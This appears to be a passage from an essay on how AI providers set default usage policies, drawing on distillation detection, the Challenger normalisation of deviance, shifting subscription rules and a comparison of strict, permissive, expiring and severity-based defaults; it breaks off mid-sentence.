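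A baseline that adapts to automated use may no longer reveal organised misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude from accounts that Anthropic linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic noticed synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods across the accounts. If heavy automated use had been part of the baseline, the amount of traffic alone would have attracted less attention. The provider could still treat automation as ordinary and check separately for coordination between accounts.

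People can also come to accept misuse through repetition. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

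Twenty-four shuttle missions had ended safely before the Challenger disaster. If each mission had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, a run of 24 safe ones would still happen about 38% of the time. Similarly, if a provider tolerates a risky use for several months without an incident, that is weaker evidence of safety than the provider may think.

Vaughan's account gives strong reason not to accept misuse just because nothing has gone wrong yet, but weaker reason to reject new uses in general. The shuttle engineers had departed from a safety standard, whereas a person who runs an agent at night has departed only from average usage. NASA also had formal reviews, but each decision became a precedent for the next, so regular reviews alone are not enough. Reviewers should therefore compare an AI use with the original rule and the reason for it, as well as with what they allowed last time.

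Users also need rules that don't change every few weeks. In February 2026 Anthropic reworded its documentation on using subscriptions with the Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents, and many people thought it had banned this use. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes an employee who called the rewording "a docs clean up" and said nothing about such use was changing. The rules for outside agents did change in April and again in May. A subscriber who had organised their work around one of these agents would have had to adjust twice.

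Stable rules don't require a fixed baseline of normal use. A provider can keep its bans on phishing and reselling access unchanged while it updates its picture of ordinary traffic every week. "Ordinary use" is a poor basis for a stable rule because what counts as ordinary depends on what other users are doing.

### Four default policies

A provider has to decide what happens to a new use before it knows much about it. Each of these defaults fails different people:

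| Default | Whom it fails |
|---|---|
| Strict: restrict new uses until someone approves them | People with new or rare legitimate uses |
| Permissive: allow new uses until someone shows harm | Victims of new misuse, and customers who lose capacity to heavy users |
| Expiring: end each restriction on a set date unless staff renew it | Victims when a needed restriction lapses, and legitimate users when staff renew without checking |
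| By severity: be stricter where the possible harm is worse | Professionals in dangerous fields, and victims of many small harms |

A provider may never hear from the people a strict default wrongly restricts. Permissive defaults cause more visible damage. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025) reports that one Claude subscriber had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. Such heavy use can make the service less available to others, who then have reason to complain. A provider that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to become stricter than it should.

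Expiry dates reverse this tendency, because someone has to justify keeping a restriction. They also create work. With 120 restrictions that each last six months, staff have to review 20 a month. If they can manage only 12, eight restrictions lapse every month, and one of them might have been stopping a scam. Renewing unreviewed restrictions automatically would avoid that, but some could then remain for years without anyone checking them.

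Anthropic put an end date on a higher limit rather than on a restriction when it raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. The increase was due to end on 19 July, a date the company later moved to 31 August, according to *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). When a higher limit expires, the old restriction returns unless someone acts. An end date on the restriction itself would remove it by default.

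Setting strictness by severity puts the most caution where mistakes are worst, but a provider has to estimate the severity of a new use before seeing the results. Small harms can also add up. A scam that takes $20 from each of 100,000 people takes $2 million in total, although each message might seem too minor for a strict rule.

Setting different defaults for different levels of risk would work better than using one for everything. If the worst likely result of a use is annoyance or an overloaded server, restrictions should expire after a few months unless staff find evidence of harm. If a mistake could kill many people, a restriction should remain until experts have good evidence that lifting it is safe, and the provider should give verified, qualified people access in the meantime. This would still fail a capable virologist who belongs to no institution, because the provider could not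 safely distinguish them from someone with the same knowledge and worse intentions.
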